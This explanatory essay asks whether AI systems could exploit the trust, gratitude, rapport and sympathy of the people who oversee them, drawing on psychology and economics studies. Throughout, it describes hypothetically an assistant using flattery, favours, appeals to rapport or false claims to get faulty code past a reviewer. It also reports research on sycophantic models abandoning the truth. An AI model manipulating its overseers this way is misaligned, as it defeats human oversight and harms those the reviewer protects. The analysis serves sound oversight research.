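# Can AI systems exploit the social instincts of the people who oversee them?

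## Who are the overseers, and which social instincts are at issue?

Companies and public bodies that use artificial intelligence (AI) employ people to check what it does. These overseers bring to the job the instincts of trust, gratitude and sympathy that humans evolved for dealing with one another. Imagine a software engineer who maintains a bank's login code. For six weeks, an AI coding assistant has written changes for her to approve, and it has been pleasant to work with. It thanks her for catching mistakes and follows her naming conventions, and one Friday evening it found a fault that she would otherwise have spent the weekend fixing. Today it submits a change of 1,200 lines, which passes the automatic tests. Reading the change properly would take her two hours, and it won't reach the bank's customers unless she approves it.

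The assistant's record is relevant to her decision, because if forty earlier changes held up, the next one probably will too, at least if it is of the same kind. Its thanks are hardly relevant, since an assistant that writes faulty login code can produce equally gracious messages. But she combines both into one overall impression of a good colleague, and the worry is that a fluent system could use that impression to get poor work, or an action it has no permission to take, past her.

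### The people who check AI systems

An overseer is a person whose job is to check, grade, approve or stop what an AI system does. The engineer is also a gatekeeper, an overseer who must approve an action before it can go ahead. She decides on behalf of a principal, in this case the bank and ultimately the customers whose accounts the login code protects. If she approves a bad change, they suffer most of the harm.

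Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, use "human oversight" more narrowly, for people who watch a system while it runs and step in to limit risks, as Article 14 of the European AI Act requires for high-risk systems. They also separate the overseer from the user. When a patient talks to a mental-health chatbot, the patient is the user, and the overseer is whoever monitors the conversation for signs of danger. That difference matters for the evidence, because most experiments on how people respond to AI systems study users or paid volunteers, who have no duty to anyone else. The wider sense of the word takes in people at every stage of a system's life:

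| Overseer | What the person decides | Typical contact with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Which of two answers is better; training then steers the model toward the preferred kind | Minutes, through text alone |
| Evaluator | Whether a model passes tests of ability or safety | Days or weeks |
| Approver of an agent's actions | Whether an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, may send a payment or delete files | Many short requests a day |
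| Code maintainer | Whether a change enters a shared program | Weeks to years |
| Developer in charge of release or retirement | Whether a model goes to the public or out of service | Months, partly through other people's reports |

Raters' votes together shape the next model, though no single rater can approve or block it. A few minutes of rating leaves little time for rapport to form, but flattery in an answer could still sway a vote. The maintainer and the developer are more exposed to rapport and anything else that builds up over time.

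Ditz and colleagues adopt four requirements for effective oversight from earlier research: overseers need enough knowledge of the system and of what their interventions will do, the power to intervene, control over their own actions (which fatigue or a threat can take away), and the right intentions. Social influence such as warmth and favours acts on the requirements other than the power to intervene, since the engineer can still reject the change as easily as before. A trusting reviewer looks less closely and so knows less, and a grateful one has a reason to approve the change that has nothing to do with the bank.

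### Trust, reciprocity and rapport

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, gave what became the standard definition of trust: a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. They distinguished trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust him with bad news. By this definition, the engineer who tests every change and acts on the results is not yet trusting the assistant, but she is when she skips the two-hour read. Researchers measure trust either by such behaviour or by questionnaires, and the two methods can give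 different results.

This definition covers only parties whom the truster perceives as acting with a will of their own, so whether a person can trust a machine in this sense depends partly on how that person sees the machine. In the model that Mayer and colleagues propose, trust depends on judgements about the other party, which include its ability and its benevolence. Friendly messages can make the sender seem more benevolent while giving almost no information about its ability.

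Reciprocity is the tendency to return favours and punish slights. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers explained how natural selection could favour making sacrifices to help someone outside the family. Such help can spread if recipients tend to return it and those who take without giving lose out. Trivers argued that friendship, gratitude, sympathy, trust, suspicion and moral anger regulate this exchange. Gratitude prompts people to return help, while suspicion and anger keep cheats in check. Among people this works well, and two neighbours can help each other for decades without a contract.

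Reciprocity works less well when people repay a favour with something that belongs to somebody else. Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) tested this in *You Owe Me*. According to the American Economic Association's *You owe me* (2017), a summary for general readers, 740 students in Munich took part. Some had to choose between two products on behalf of a "client", played by another student, and one of the sellers sometimes gave them a small present first. The present came with no conditions, and the recipients understood why they had received it, but they still favoured the giver. Recipients of a gift three times the size were 22 percent less likely to do so, perhaps because a big gift looks like a bribe. Malmendier and Schmidt conclude that the usual remedies, disclosure and limits on size, may not work.

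The roles closely match those in oversight. The decision maker corresponds to the overseer, the client to the principal and the seller to the assistant. The participants match less well, because they were undergraduates in a laboratory with no career at stake, and the gifts they received came from other people. A professional reviewer might resist the influence of a gift better, and people might not see a favour from software as a favour.

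Rapport is the sense of mutual ease and understanding that builds up in conversation. Attention seems to produce much of it. In *It's the Attention That Counts*, Ohtsubo, Matsumura and colleagues (2014) asked 312 Japanese undergraduates to read short stories about a friend's support. In one story, the friend listened to the reader's problem. Its versions varied in whether the friend had already noticed that something was wrong, whether the advice solved the problem, and whether the friend listened for thirty minutes or five hours. Across the stories, attentiveness accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in how close readers felt to the friend, and benefit for under 2 percent. In a second study with 105 students, the figures were 32 and 5 percent. Attentiveness also made readers more willing to help the friend in return.

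In the laboratory experiments that followed, participants did a trivia task with an attentive partner they believed was another participant but was actually a computer program. They still felt closer to it. So a machine can supply the cue, at least when people think it is a person. The experiments don't show whether this also happens when people know they are dealing with a machine, as every overseer of an AI system does.

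### Why a cheap cue loses its meaning

Warmth, praise and favours are social cues, features of behaviour that people read as signs about a partner, and with good reason. Ohtsubo and colleagues point out that attention is limited, so people who give it to one person have less left for others, which makes their attention fair evidence of whom they value. A favour is similar evidence, because the giver spends time or money that could have gone elsewhere.

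Biologists have argued for decades about why signals like these stay honest. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) argues that they stay honest because faking them would do the faker more harm than good. A male in poor condition who grew a showy tail would lose more in survival than he gained in mates, while a healthy male may lose nothing on balance. The paper rejects the best-known explanation, Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle of 1975, which holds that signals are honest because they are wasteful, and only a healthy peacock can spare so much for a tail. It bases this on its reading of the mathematical models, including the one that other biologists took as proof of Zahavi's idea.

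A simplified inequality captures the point. Let *b* be the benefit of being believed, *c*(true) the cost of the signal to a sender who has the advertised quality, and *c*(fake) the cost to one who lacks it. The signal separates the two when

*c*(true) < *b* < *c*(fake).

A signal can be honest even if it places no burden on an honest sender. Its honesty depends on trade-offs that make bluffing a bad bargain. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?* explains that when good and poor senders face the same trade-offs, nothing stops both from sending the same signal, and bluffers thrive.

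AI assistants come close to that case. Thanking a reviewer takes a system almost no effort, and being patient with one reviewer need not make it less patient with another. The effort is the same whether the system's code is sound or faulty. Any benefit outweighs it in both cases, so a reviewer can't use the cue to tell which code is sound. Some favours are more informative. Finding the Friday fault took skill, so the engineer learned something about the assistant's ability. She learned much less about whether it cares for her interests, though the same favour from a colleague would have suggested that the colleague did.

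In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured a breakdown of this sort in a real market. On Freelancer.com, employers post jobs such as building a website or a program, and freelancers answer with a price and a short written proposal. Before AI could write the proposals, tailoring one to the job took effort, and that effort predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job successfully. Employers valued this signal. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, where bids ran from $30 to $250. After language models came into wide use, tailoring no longer predicted successful completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort. In a simulation of the market without the signal, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 percent less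 often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

These employers were spending their own money on real work, which makes them a better guide to professional reviewers than most student samples. Once tailoring a cover letter became easy, they were much less willing to pay for it. This is a serious reason to doubt that overseers would stay exploitable for long, because people can learn that a cue is no longer informative. But participants in the gift experiment saw through the gesture and repaid it anyway. The difference may be in the kind of cue. Employers read a cover letter as evidence and can give it less weight. A felt obligation does not depend on believing anything about the giver, so there may be no belief to revise.

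### Persuasion and manipulation

Changing an overseer's mind is often legitimate, as when an assistant shows an engineer why her objection is mistaken. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influencing a person's beliefs or actions in a way they could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence, which the person can examine and reject. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken the person's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief. Coercion falls outside persuasion because it uses threats or other incentives too strong to refuse.

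At the bank, an assistant that explains the risky lines to the engineer is using rational persuasion. Reminding her of the rescued weekend just as she hesitates would be manipulation, even though the reminder is true. Claiming that a colleague has already checked the change, when nobody has, would be deception, and threatening to expose something private would be coercion.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that this distinction is hard to sustain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and shames the client's body in the same session. Rapport is especially hard to classify because, as they note, it makes people more receptive to both good arguments and manipulation. They say a model can build it through politeness, claims of shared interests, mirroring, praise, agreeableness and statements about the relationship. An overseer who feels at ease with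 a system may listen to it better but also check it less.

### What exploitation would require

For a system to exploit an overseer's social instincts, three things must hold together, and experiments and real cases can test each of them.

An AI can exploit a social instinct in its overseers only if they respond to the cue even when they know it comes from an AI. The fact that people feel grateful to a human giver, or close to a program they mistake for a person, doesn't show this. Overseers know they are dealing with an AI, and some will discount its compliments, as employers on Freelancer.com came to discount tailored proposals.

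The response must also change an oversight decision. The engineer could grow fond of the assistant and still read all 1,200 lines. Liking, trust reported on a questionnaire and even changed opinions do not necessarily lead to a wrong approval, particularly where tests or a second reviewer also check the work. A reviewer can also approve too much without feeling any warmth, through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

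Finally, the system must produce the cue because it has that effect. Biologists make a similar distinction. Ohtsubo and colleagues, following John Maynard Smith and David Harper, describe a signal as behaviour that evolved because it alters what others do, whereas a cue may inform others only by accident. An assistant's courtesy may be an accident, picked up from polite human writing. It may instead persist because raters rewarded it during training, or because a system planning toward some goal takes the reviewer's likely reaction into account. Neither the training rewards nor the planning requires feelings or a conscious scheme. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this kind of planning, in which a system with goals contrary to its developers' manipulates company staff to weaken the controls around it.

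This last condition is the hardest to establish. The definition of manipulation from El-Sayed and colleagues does not settle it, because it depends on what an output is likely to do to a person, not on why the system produced it. The bank gets the same faulty code whatever the reason, but a better review procedure may be enough to prevent it if courtesy sways the engineer only by accident. If the system produces courtesy because it sways her, blocking that cue may lead the system to use another.

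## Do people trust an AI and return its favours as they would with a person?

The engineer at the bank knows that her assistant is software, so its thanks and favours can sway her only if they work despite this. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues proposed that people apply social habits to computers without thinking about it, even though the same people will agree, if asked, that a computer is not human and that nobody should treat it as one. The researchers called this idea "computers are social actors", and designers of chatbots and robots have relied on it ever since.

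### Politeness towards a desktop computer

People rate an interviewer more kindly when that interviewer asks for the rating than when somebody else does. In 1994, Nass and his colleagues tested whether people treat a computer the same way. They used a desktop computer that had no face, voice or name and never called itself "I". Students read twenty facts about American culture on its screen, then took a twelve-question test on it. The computer told every student that eight answers were right and praised its own teaching. The students then rated its performance on adjectives such as "competent" and "warm", ten of them on the same computer and ten on an identical one in the next room. Those who used the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from the others, as though they were being polite to it.

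Later experiments tested whether people return a computer's favours. In 1997 B. J. Fogg and Nass found that people whose computer had helped them with one task did more work for that computer in an unrelated task. In 2000 Youngme Moon had a computer exchange increasingly personal information with people. When the same computer later showed them twenty products, they reported a higher likelihood of buying than people who saw the products on a different computer.

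Nass and his co-author Byron Reeves traced this to evolution. Before computers, nearly everything that behaved socially was a living creature, usually a person, so the brain never needed a separate way of responding to machines. They concluded that everybody responds like this, whatever their age or knowledge. If they were right, an overseer's expertise would be no protection.

Nobody repeated the 1994 experiment exactly until Heyselaar (2023), whose paper *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* used the original scripts with 132 participants at a Dutch university ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors"). This time both groups gave the computer an average of 5.7. She suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. The students of 1994 used computers for email and word processing, and a machine that evaluated their answers was new to them.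 If she is right, people will in time stop treating chatbots as social partners too.

Heyselaar's result seriously weakens the claim that the response is universal and automatic, but it gives less support to her own explanation, that the response depends on the technology being new. The original study had only ten students in each group, so the difference it found may have been due to chance. Heyselaar also points out that people now expect computers to share data, so her participants may have been polite in both rooms. The other evidence fits her explanation only loosely. One of the studies she lists as finding no effect because the technology had become familiar was on a text chatbot from 2003, when few people can have been used to chatbots.

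A language model also differs from a desktop computer in its social cues, as well as in being newer. The computer in the experiment gave hardly any, while the engineer's assistant remembers her naming conventions and thanks her for the bug she caught. If newness drives people's social response, the response should fade over months of daily use, and a code maintainer would be among the first to lose it. It need not weaken with long use if rich social cues drive it. One replication with a deliberately plain computer can't show which explanation is right.

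### Equal trust, less generosity

Much more evidence comes from studies that compare machine partners with human ones directly. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, gathered 162 such studies and pooled 468 effect sizes from 146 of them. They included only studies in which the machine performed as well as the human partner. Otherwise, lower trust in the machine might simply be a sensible response to worse work.

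The table gives some of their results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. A negative figure means the machine got less than the person did. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Response to the partner | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous or helpful behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
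| Moral engagement, including guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| Seeing the partner as competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Trust, measured by behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Trust, as a state of mind | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Rapport | 0.17 | −0.88 to 1.23 | 3 |

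A Bayesian analysis favours "no difference" by about thirteen to one when trust in machines and in people is measured by behaviour. People may still feel slightly less trust in machines. Rapport also looks equal, but that estimate comes from three studies and its interval runs from a large disadvantage for machines to a large advantage, so it is very weak evidence.

However, people shared less with a machine than with a person in dictator games, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give away. They also behaved less morally towards machines and felt less guilt. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people value machine and human partners about equally for what they do, but don't value machines for their own sake in the same way.

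If this holds for the engineer, she would skip the two-hour read about as readily for a reliable assistant as for a reliable colleague, but she would be less inclined to be kind to the assistant than to the colleague. A system would then be more likely to win her approval by building a good record than by appealing to her sympathy.

The gap in warmth may be smaller for overseers than it is on average. People liked the machine much less than the human partner when the two looked different (−0.54), but almost as much when they looked the same (−0.06). Many overseers see a system only as text on a screen, which is also how they deal with a colleague in another city.

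The results also depended on how researchers ran the studies. Participants who read a description and imagined dealing with a machine rated it much lower than a person on qualities such as empathy and attention to their needs (−0.71). There was no such gap in studies with a live exchange (0.08). The comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies with somewhat different questions, but it is still a reason for caution when a reviewer predicts that a machine's manner could never affect her.

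These studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, and most predate today's systems. The "machine" could be a robot, a program following fixed rules, or a hidden person posing as a machine. The participants, who were 29 years old on average, mostly played games, dealt with a service, took a lesson or had a conversation. These activities are quite different from overseeing an AI at work, such as checking its code for a bank.

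### A favour repaid at someone else's expense

Most of this research leaves out the principal, and the Munich gift experiment shows why that matters. Malmendier and Schmidt described its design in a 2012 working paper, an earlier version with 356 students. A decision maker earns a fixed wage of 20 tokens a round and is told to choose whichever of two products is better for a client. Each product is a gamble on a coin toss. One might pay the client 5 or 11 tokens, and the other 3 or 17. The seller of the chosen product earns 16 tokens, and the other seller earns nothing.

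Before the sellers know what their products are worth, one of them gets an extra token. He can keep it or give it to the decision maker, who then receives two. Partners change anonymously after each of the twenty rounds, and the sellers never find out which product she picked. So she can't learn anything about the product from the gift, and returning the favour can't earn her another one.

In rounds where gifts were impossible, decision makers chose what the client would have chosen 92 percent of the time, so they understood the task. They picked the potential giver's product in 34 percent of those rounds, compared with 68 percent after a gift and 21 percent when the potential giver had kept the token. Some of the givers' products were six points worse on average and a worse choice whatever one's attitude to risk. Decision makers still chose them almost half the time after a gift, compared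 with less than 10 percent of the time when gifts were impossible.

When the decision maker buys for herself, she still leans towards the giver if the products are close. But if the giver's product is six points worse, she picks it less than 5 percent of the time. People were far more willing to repay a gift when the client bore the cost.

Malmendier and Schmidt explain this with a small change to the usual theory of social preferences. The decision maker cares about her own payoff, and also about everybody else's with a weight *α* between 0 and 1. A gift multiplies the giver's weight by some number *k* greater than 1, which varies from person to person. Suppose the giver's product costs the client *Δ* tokens compared with the rival's. Choosing it hands the giver 16 tokens, worth 16*kα* to her. Choosing the rival's product hands the rival 16 tokens and saves the client *Δ*, worth 16*α* +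 *αΔ*. She favours the giver when the first amount is larger, which works out as

*k* > 1 + *Δ*/16.

With a loss of six tokens, *k* has to exceed 1.375, so a modest rise in her concern for the giver is enough. When she buys for herself, the loss comes out of her own payoff, which counts in full, and the condition becomes

*k* > 1 + *Δ*/(16*α*).

If she gives other people a weight of 0.2, *k* now has to exceed 2.875. The client gets little protection because she gives the client no more weight than a stranger.

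Like this decision maker, an overseer earns a salary that doesn't depend on any single approval, acts for people who mostly can't watch her, and can tell good work from bad if she looks. Schmidt told the American Economic Association that he returns his students' presents because he fears the gifts might affect his grading.

Decision makers saw through the gift and also knew how much it had swayed them. They estimated that they had chosen the client's preferred product 64 percent of the time, which was almost exactly right. Of the 15 who admitted that the gift had swayed them, two thirds strongly agreed that they liked the giver better, and only a fifth strongly agreed that they felt obliged to buy from him. So the gift may work more through liking than through a sense of debt, but these answers come from only 24 decision makers.

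The usual remedies, disclosure and the threat of punishment, did little to weaken the effect of a gift, according to the published article's online appendix. A gift raised the giver's chances of being chosen by 29 percentage points compared with rounds without gifts. The rise was 22 points when the researchers disclosed the gift and the choice to the client, and 21 when they also added the possibility of punishment. Neither figure differed reliably from 29. A gift three times as large still added 16 points.

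In the working paper's version, clients could offer the decision maker a tenth of their profits. When they did, the gift no longer swayed decision makers towards the worst products. When clients could have offered a share but didn't, decision makers chose the giver's much worse product two thirds of the time. Overseers who feel undervalued by their employer might be similarly easy to win over, although the participants in Munich were not working for an employer.

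Gifts may influence professionals too. Drug companies give doctors mugs, lunches and trips to conferences, and Malmendier and Schmidt cite a review by Wazana (2000) of 29 studies that linked such gifts to more prescriptions of the sponsor's drugs. The link could have causes other than a wish to return the favour, such as real information about the drug provided at a sponsored meal or a doctor's hope of another invitation. Doctors also seem less candid with themselves than the Munich students. In a survey by Steinman and colleagues (2001), 39 percent of medical residents believed that gifts affected their own prescribing, while 84 percent believed that gifts affected other doctors' prescribing.

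A field experiment on sales between businesses comes closer to isolating the effect of a gift. When sales representatives gave buyers toothpaste at the start of a negotiation, they brought in more than twice as much revenue on average as when they didn't. With store managers, the increase was over 300 percent. These buyers were doing their ordinary jobs, so the Munich result probably isn't specific to students playing with tokens.

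### When the giver is a machine

In Malmendier and Schmidt's model, a gift multiplies the concern the recipient already has for the giver. A favour from a machine should therefore have no effect on someone who cares nothing for its welfare, and a small effect on someone who cares a little. The low generosity towards machines in the pooled studies suggests that gifts from machines have a weaker effect than gifts from people, unless recipients return favours out of habit, without thinking about who benefits.

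*Can a Robot Bribe a Human?* (Sandoval, Brandstetter and Bartneck, 2016) tested whether people return a robot's favours, using a small humanoid robot and 60 participants in New Zealand. Each participant played twenty rounds of rock, paper, scissors against the robot and earned 50 cents for every win. In half the sessions, the robot cheated to lose at set points by changing its gesture after seeing the participant's card, which raised the participant's winnings by 20 to 25 percent. After the game, the robot asked the participant to help with a tedious job, describing printed icons to it for as long as they were willing.

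Nearly everyone agreed to help, but participants described an average of 5.5 icons for the generous robot, which had cheated, and 10.1 for the honest one. The cheating robot did worst when it had announced during the game that it would need help later. In that version, participants described fewer than four icons for it and thirteen for the honest robot. With vaguer remarks, such as telling the participant to enjoy the extra money, they described about seven for each robot. Participants still rated the cheating robot as slightly more likeable.

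The experiment doesn't rule out that machines can buy favours. The robot's gift broke the rules of a game that participants had been told to play fairly, and some took it for a malfunction. Each version had only about fifteen people, so one or two patient participants could shift the average considerably. Sandoval and colleagues also had no human briber for comparison. The difference between liking the robot and helping it still matters, because anyone relying on the questionnaire alone would have concluded that the bribe worked.

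Economic games offer a cleaner test. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. Some played a trust game, in which the first player can either end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide the outcome. The second player can then give each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. A second player who splits the gains gives up 30 points to repay the first player's trust. Others played the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time and each does better by betraying a partner who cooperates.

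Participants in the United States cooperated significantly less with an AI than with a person. They felt bad about exploiting a human partner but not about exploiting a machine. In earlier experiments, people expected the machine to cooperate as much as a person would but took advantage of it more often, so a lack of trust did not explain their behaviour. In Japan, participants cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either. Karpus and colleagues collected the Japanese data in 2021 and the American data before that, so these players had no experience of today's chatbots. The difference between the countries is hard to reconcile with a fixed instinct to treat every social machine as a person. Findings about American overseers may therefore not apply to Japanese ones.

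But these experiments may all underestimate the risk to oversight, because repaying the machine meant giving up something of one's own. Players in the trust game would have used their winnings, and the people in New Zealand gave the robot their time. An engineer who approves a faulty change as a kindness to her assistant saves herself two hours of reading, and the bank's customers bear the loss. In Munich, having someone else bear the loss raised the figure for the worst products from less than 5 percent to almost half. Goodwill too weak to make somebody give up 30 points might still be strong enough to sway a decision when other people bear the loss.

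None of the experiments with machines included a client. The natural next step would be to repeat the Munich experiment with professional buyers as the decision makers and an openly artificial seller that sends a friendly message with its token. Until then, the case that an overseer would return an AI's favour rests on combining two separate findings. People readily return favours even when doing so harms a third party, and they keep some goodwill towards machines, though less than towards people.

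### Partners that can talk

Language models differ from the older machines most obviously in conversation. In the first large test of what this changes, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each time. Partners exchanged messages before each choice. The researchers told participants whether they were dealing with a person or a machine, which is closer to an overseer's situation than concealing it.

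The models played one of three characters. The selfish one pursued only its own winnings, the cooperative one always tried to help, and the fair one balanced its own interest against the common interest, slightly favouring its own. People cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with other people; the difference was a tenth of a standard deviation and could easily be due to chance. They cooperated with the cooperative agents about half a standard deviation less than with people, and with the selfish agents about one standard deviation less.

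So people no longer hold back with every machine, even when they know it is one. But they did not treat the unconditionally kind agents best. Participants who met these helpful agents were split over whether others would repay such kindness or exploit it. Across the three characters, people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke a promise. This is only a correlation, and the characters differed in other ways, but it fits the American results from the earlier games, where people took advantage of machines they expected to cooperate. A coding assistant that never refuses or complains is more like the helpful character than the fair one.

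Participants rated the fair agents as more trustworthy and more likeable than human partners, by about one standard deviation in each case, but broke their promises to these agents more often than their promises to people. This behaviour is more reassuring about overseers than the ratings are, because it suggests that a person can think very well of a machine and still feel free to break a promise to it. Since partners changed every round, though, Wang and colleagues measured a general readiness to cooperate and could not test whether gratitude towards one partner builds up over weeks.

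Other recent work suggests that people have stronger social reactions to machines that use language fluently. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment of *When Trust Collides* (2025), 87 percent of participants said they were more inclined to reward or punish a language model than an AI that followed fixed rules, and 83 percent condemned the language model more when it betrayed them. Reciprocity includes punishing slights as well as returning favours. The paper attributes the difference partly to natural language, which leads people to see the model as human. However, 60 percent preferred the rule-based agent for its reliability. All these figures come from a questionnaire, and they compare two kinds of AI rather than an AI with a person.

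People's remaining reserve towards an AI can disappear when they don't know they are talking to one. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), an experiment on romance scams, 22 people exchanged messages with a human partner and with a language model that passed for human. They trusted the model more, complied with its requests more often and sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. When asked afterwards, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which partner had been the machine. The sample is tiny, and overseers know they are dealing with an AI, at least when it writes under its own name. The result is more relevant to cases where a system could write to a reviewer while posing as a colleague.

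Sympathy may cause overseers more difficulty than gratitude, because it can arise just when a system fails. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 244 people labelled twenty pictures with a chatbot. The chatbot got the first twelve right and the last eight wrong. It then apologised, explained its mistakes and promised to improve. Participants whose chatbot had a human-like identity or expressed more emotion felt more empathy for it, offered it more comfort and were more willing to help it.

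Li and colleagues found that giving a chatbot a name and some emotional language made people kinder to it after a run of eight errors, although its accuracy was the same in every version. Such a run ought to make a reviewer stricter. The study measured comfort and willingness to help, but not whether people would have let the wrong labels through.

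## What do flattery and long companionship do to people's judgement of an AI?

Flattery is a bigger danger to oversight than pity if it makes a system's work look better, because an overseer who feels sorry for a system may still see that its work is bad. Researchers call a system sycophantic when it agrees with people or praises them more than the facts warrant. Several experiments since 2025 have asked people to judge a system that had just been sycophantic towards them.

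### How people rate a system that agrees with them

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 adults in the United States discuss a real quarrel from their lives with a chatbot, in a live chat of eight exchanges. They first asked applicants whether they had been through something very similar to one of four situations, such as leaving somebody out or interfering in somebody else's business, and turned away about half.

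Each participant talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o with one of two sets of hidden instructions. One version treated the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The flattering version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do.

The flattering version left people 25 percent more convinced that they had been in the right than the critical version did, and 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers 9 percent higher, trusted its ability 8 percent more and its integrity 9 percent more, and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again.

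The quality rating matters most for oversight, because a rater's job is to judge the quality of answers. The difference was small, about half a point on a seven-point scale, but it could change the result of a close vote, and raters' votes shape the next model. (In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.) Participants also didn't seem to notice the flattery, since they called the flattering version "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one.

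In the *Science* version of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether flattery sways people less when they think it comes from an AI. They had 801 people read a reply to an invented dilemma. Some believed that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Readers trusted the "AI" reply less and thought it worse, but flattery shifted their view of who was in the right just as much. In a similar experiment, a warm and chatty style made no difference to that view. If this holds at the bank, the engineer should worry less about her assistant's thanks than about its readiness to agree with her.

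Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took neutral answers as approval. The higher ratings may therefore partly reflect people's dislike of a chatbot that condemns them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. It compared four versions of one OpenAI model: one told to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful, one told to flatter mildly, one told to flatter heavily, and one given no special instructions. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version.

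On five-point scales, the accurate version scored 3.66 for respect and the heavily flattering version scored 4.47. For trust, the accurate version scored 3.73 and the ordinary version scored 4.26. Neither flattering version did reliably better than the ordinary one on respect, satisfaction or trust. The ordinary version was already very agreeable, siding with the user in 72 to 80 percent of cases in tests where a neutral model would do so half the time.

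Naveed and Fain also tested how well each version kept to the truth when a user repeatedly insisted on something false. The accurate version still had the right answer at the end in 82 percent of cases, the ordinary one in 60 percent and the heavily flattering one in 9 percent. All four did equally well on neutral questions without pressure. Participants didn't see these tests, so they weren't knowingly choosing falsehood, and they may have disliked the accurate version's manner more than its disagreement. But the result suggests that if the engineer objects to a line of code that is in fact correct, an assistant that defends the line may strike her as less respectful and less trustworthy than one that gives in and makes the code worse.

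Flattery wins people over only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies about conflicts at work and in private life, ranging from critical to heavily flattering. Ratings were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and lower for critical ones and for heavy flattery, which people recognised. An overseer would probably see through an assistant that called her every comment brilliant, but mild agreement is harder to catch because it looks like good judgement.

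### What weeks of conversation add

A code maintainer works with the same system for much longer than a single chat. Three randomised trials followed people over several weeks: *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI; *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025); and *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026).

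| Trial | Participants | Contact with the AI | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | Text or one of two voices; personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, and another 1,506 who talked to it once | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | How far the model sought a relationship; emotional or political topics; memory of earlier chats |
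| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | Every other day for three weeks | An agreeing, neutral or challenging AI, or no AI |

Kirk and colleagues had the finest control over the AI's manner. They found a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with seeking a relationship: joking, expressing feelings, claiming life experiences and showing an interest in the user. They added or subtracted measured amounts of this pattern to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm.

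People found the warmer versions 7 points more engaging and 5 points more likeable on a 100-point scale, but no more helpful (the difference was 0.2 points, which could easily be chance). The warm versions' lead over the cold ones on engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, partly because people had grown to like the cold ones more.

However, people who talked to the warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less. At the end, 44 percent of participants chose to spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the AI. People who had talked to it for a month were about twice as likely to do so as those who had talked to it once, though the researchers hadn't assigned people to the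 two groups at random. A moderate amount of warmth had the strongest effect, and the typical model released in 2025 was not far below that level.

The finding on helpfulness is good news for oversight, since people grew fond of a system without overrating its usefulness. Ibrahim and colleagues' results are less reassuring, perhaps because they varied how much the AI agreed with people and kept its tone the same. In their three-week trial, people found conversations with the agreeing AI more helpful and intended more strongly to act on its advice. They also felt increasingly understood by it, although it had no memory of earlier conversations.

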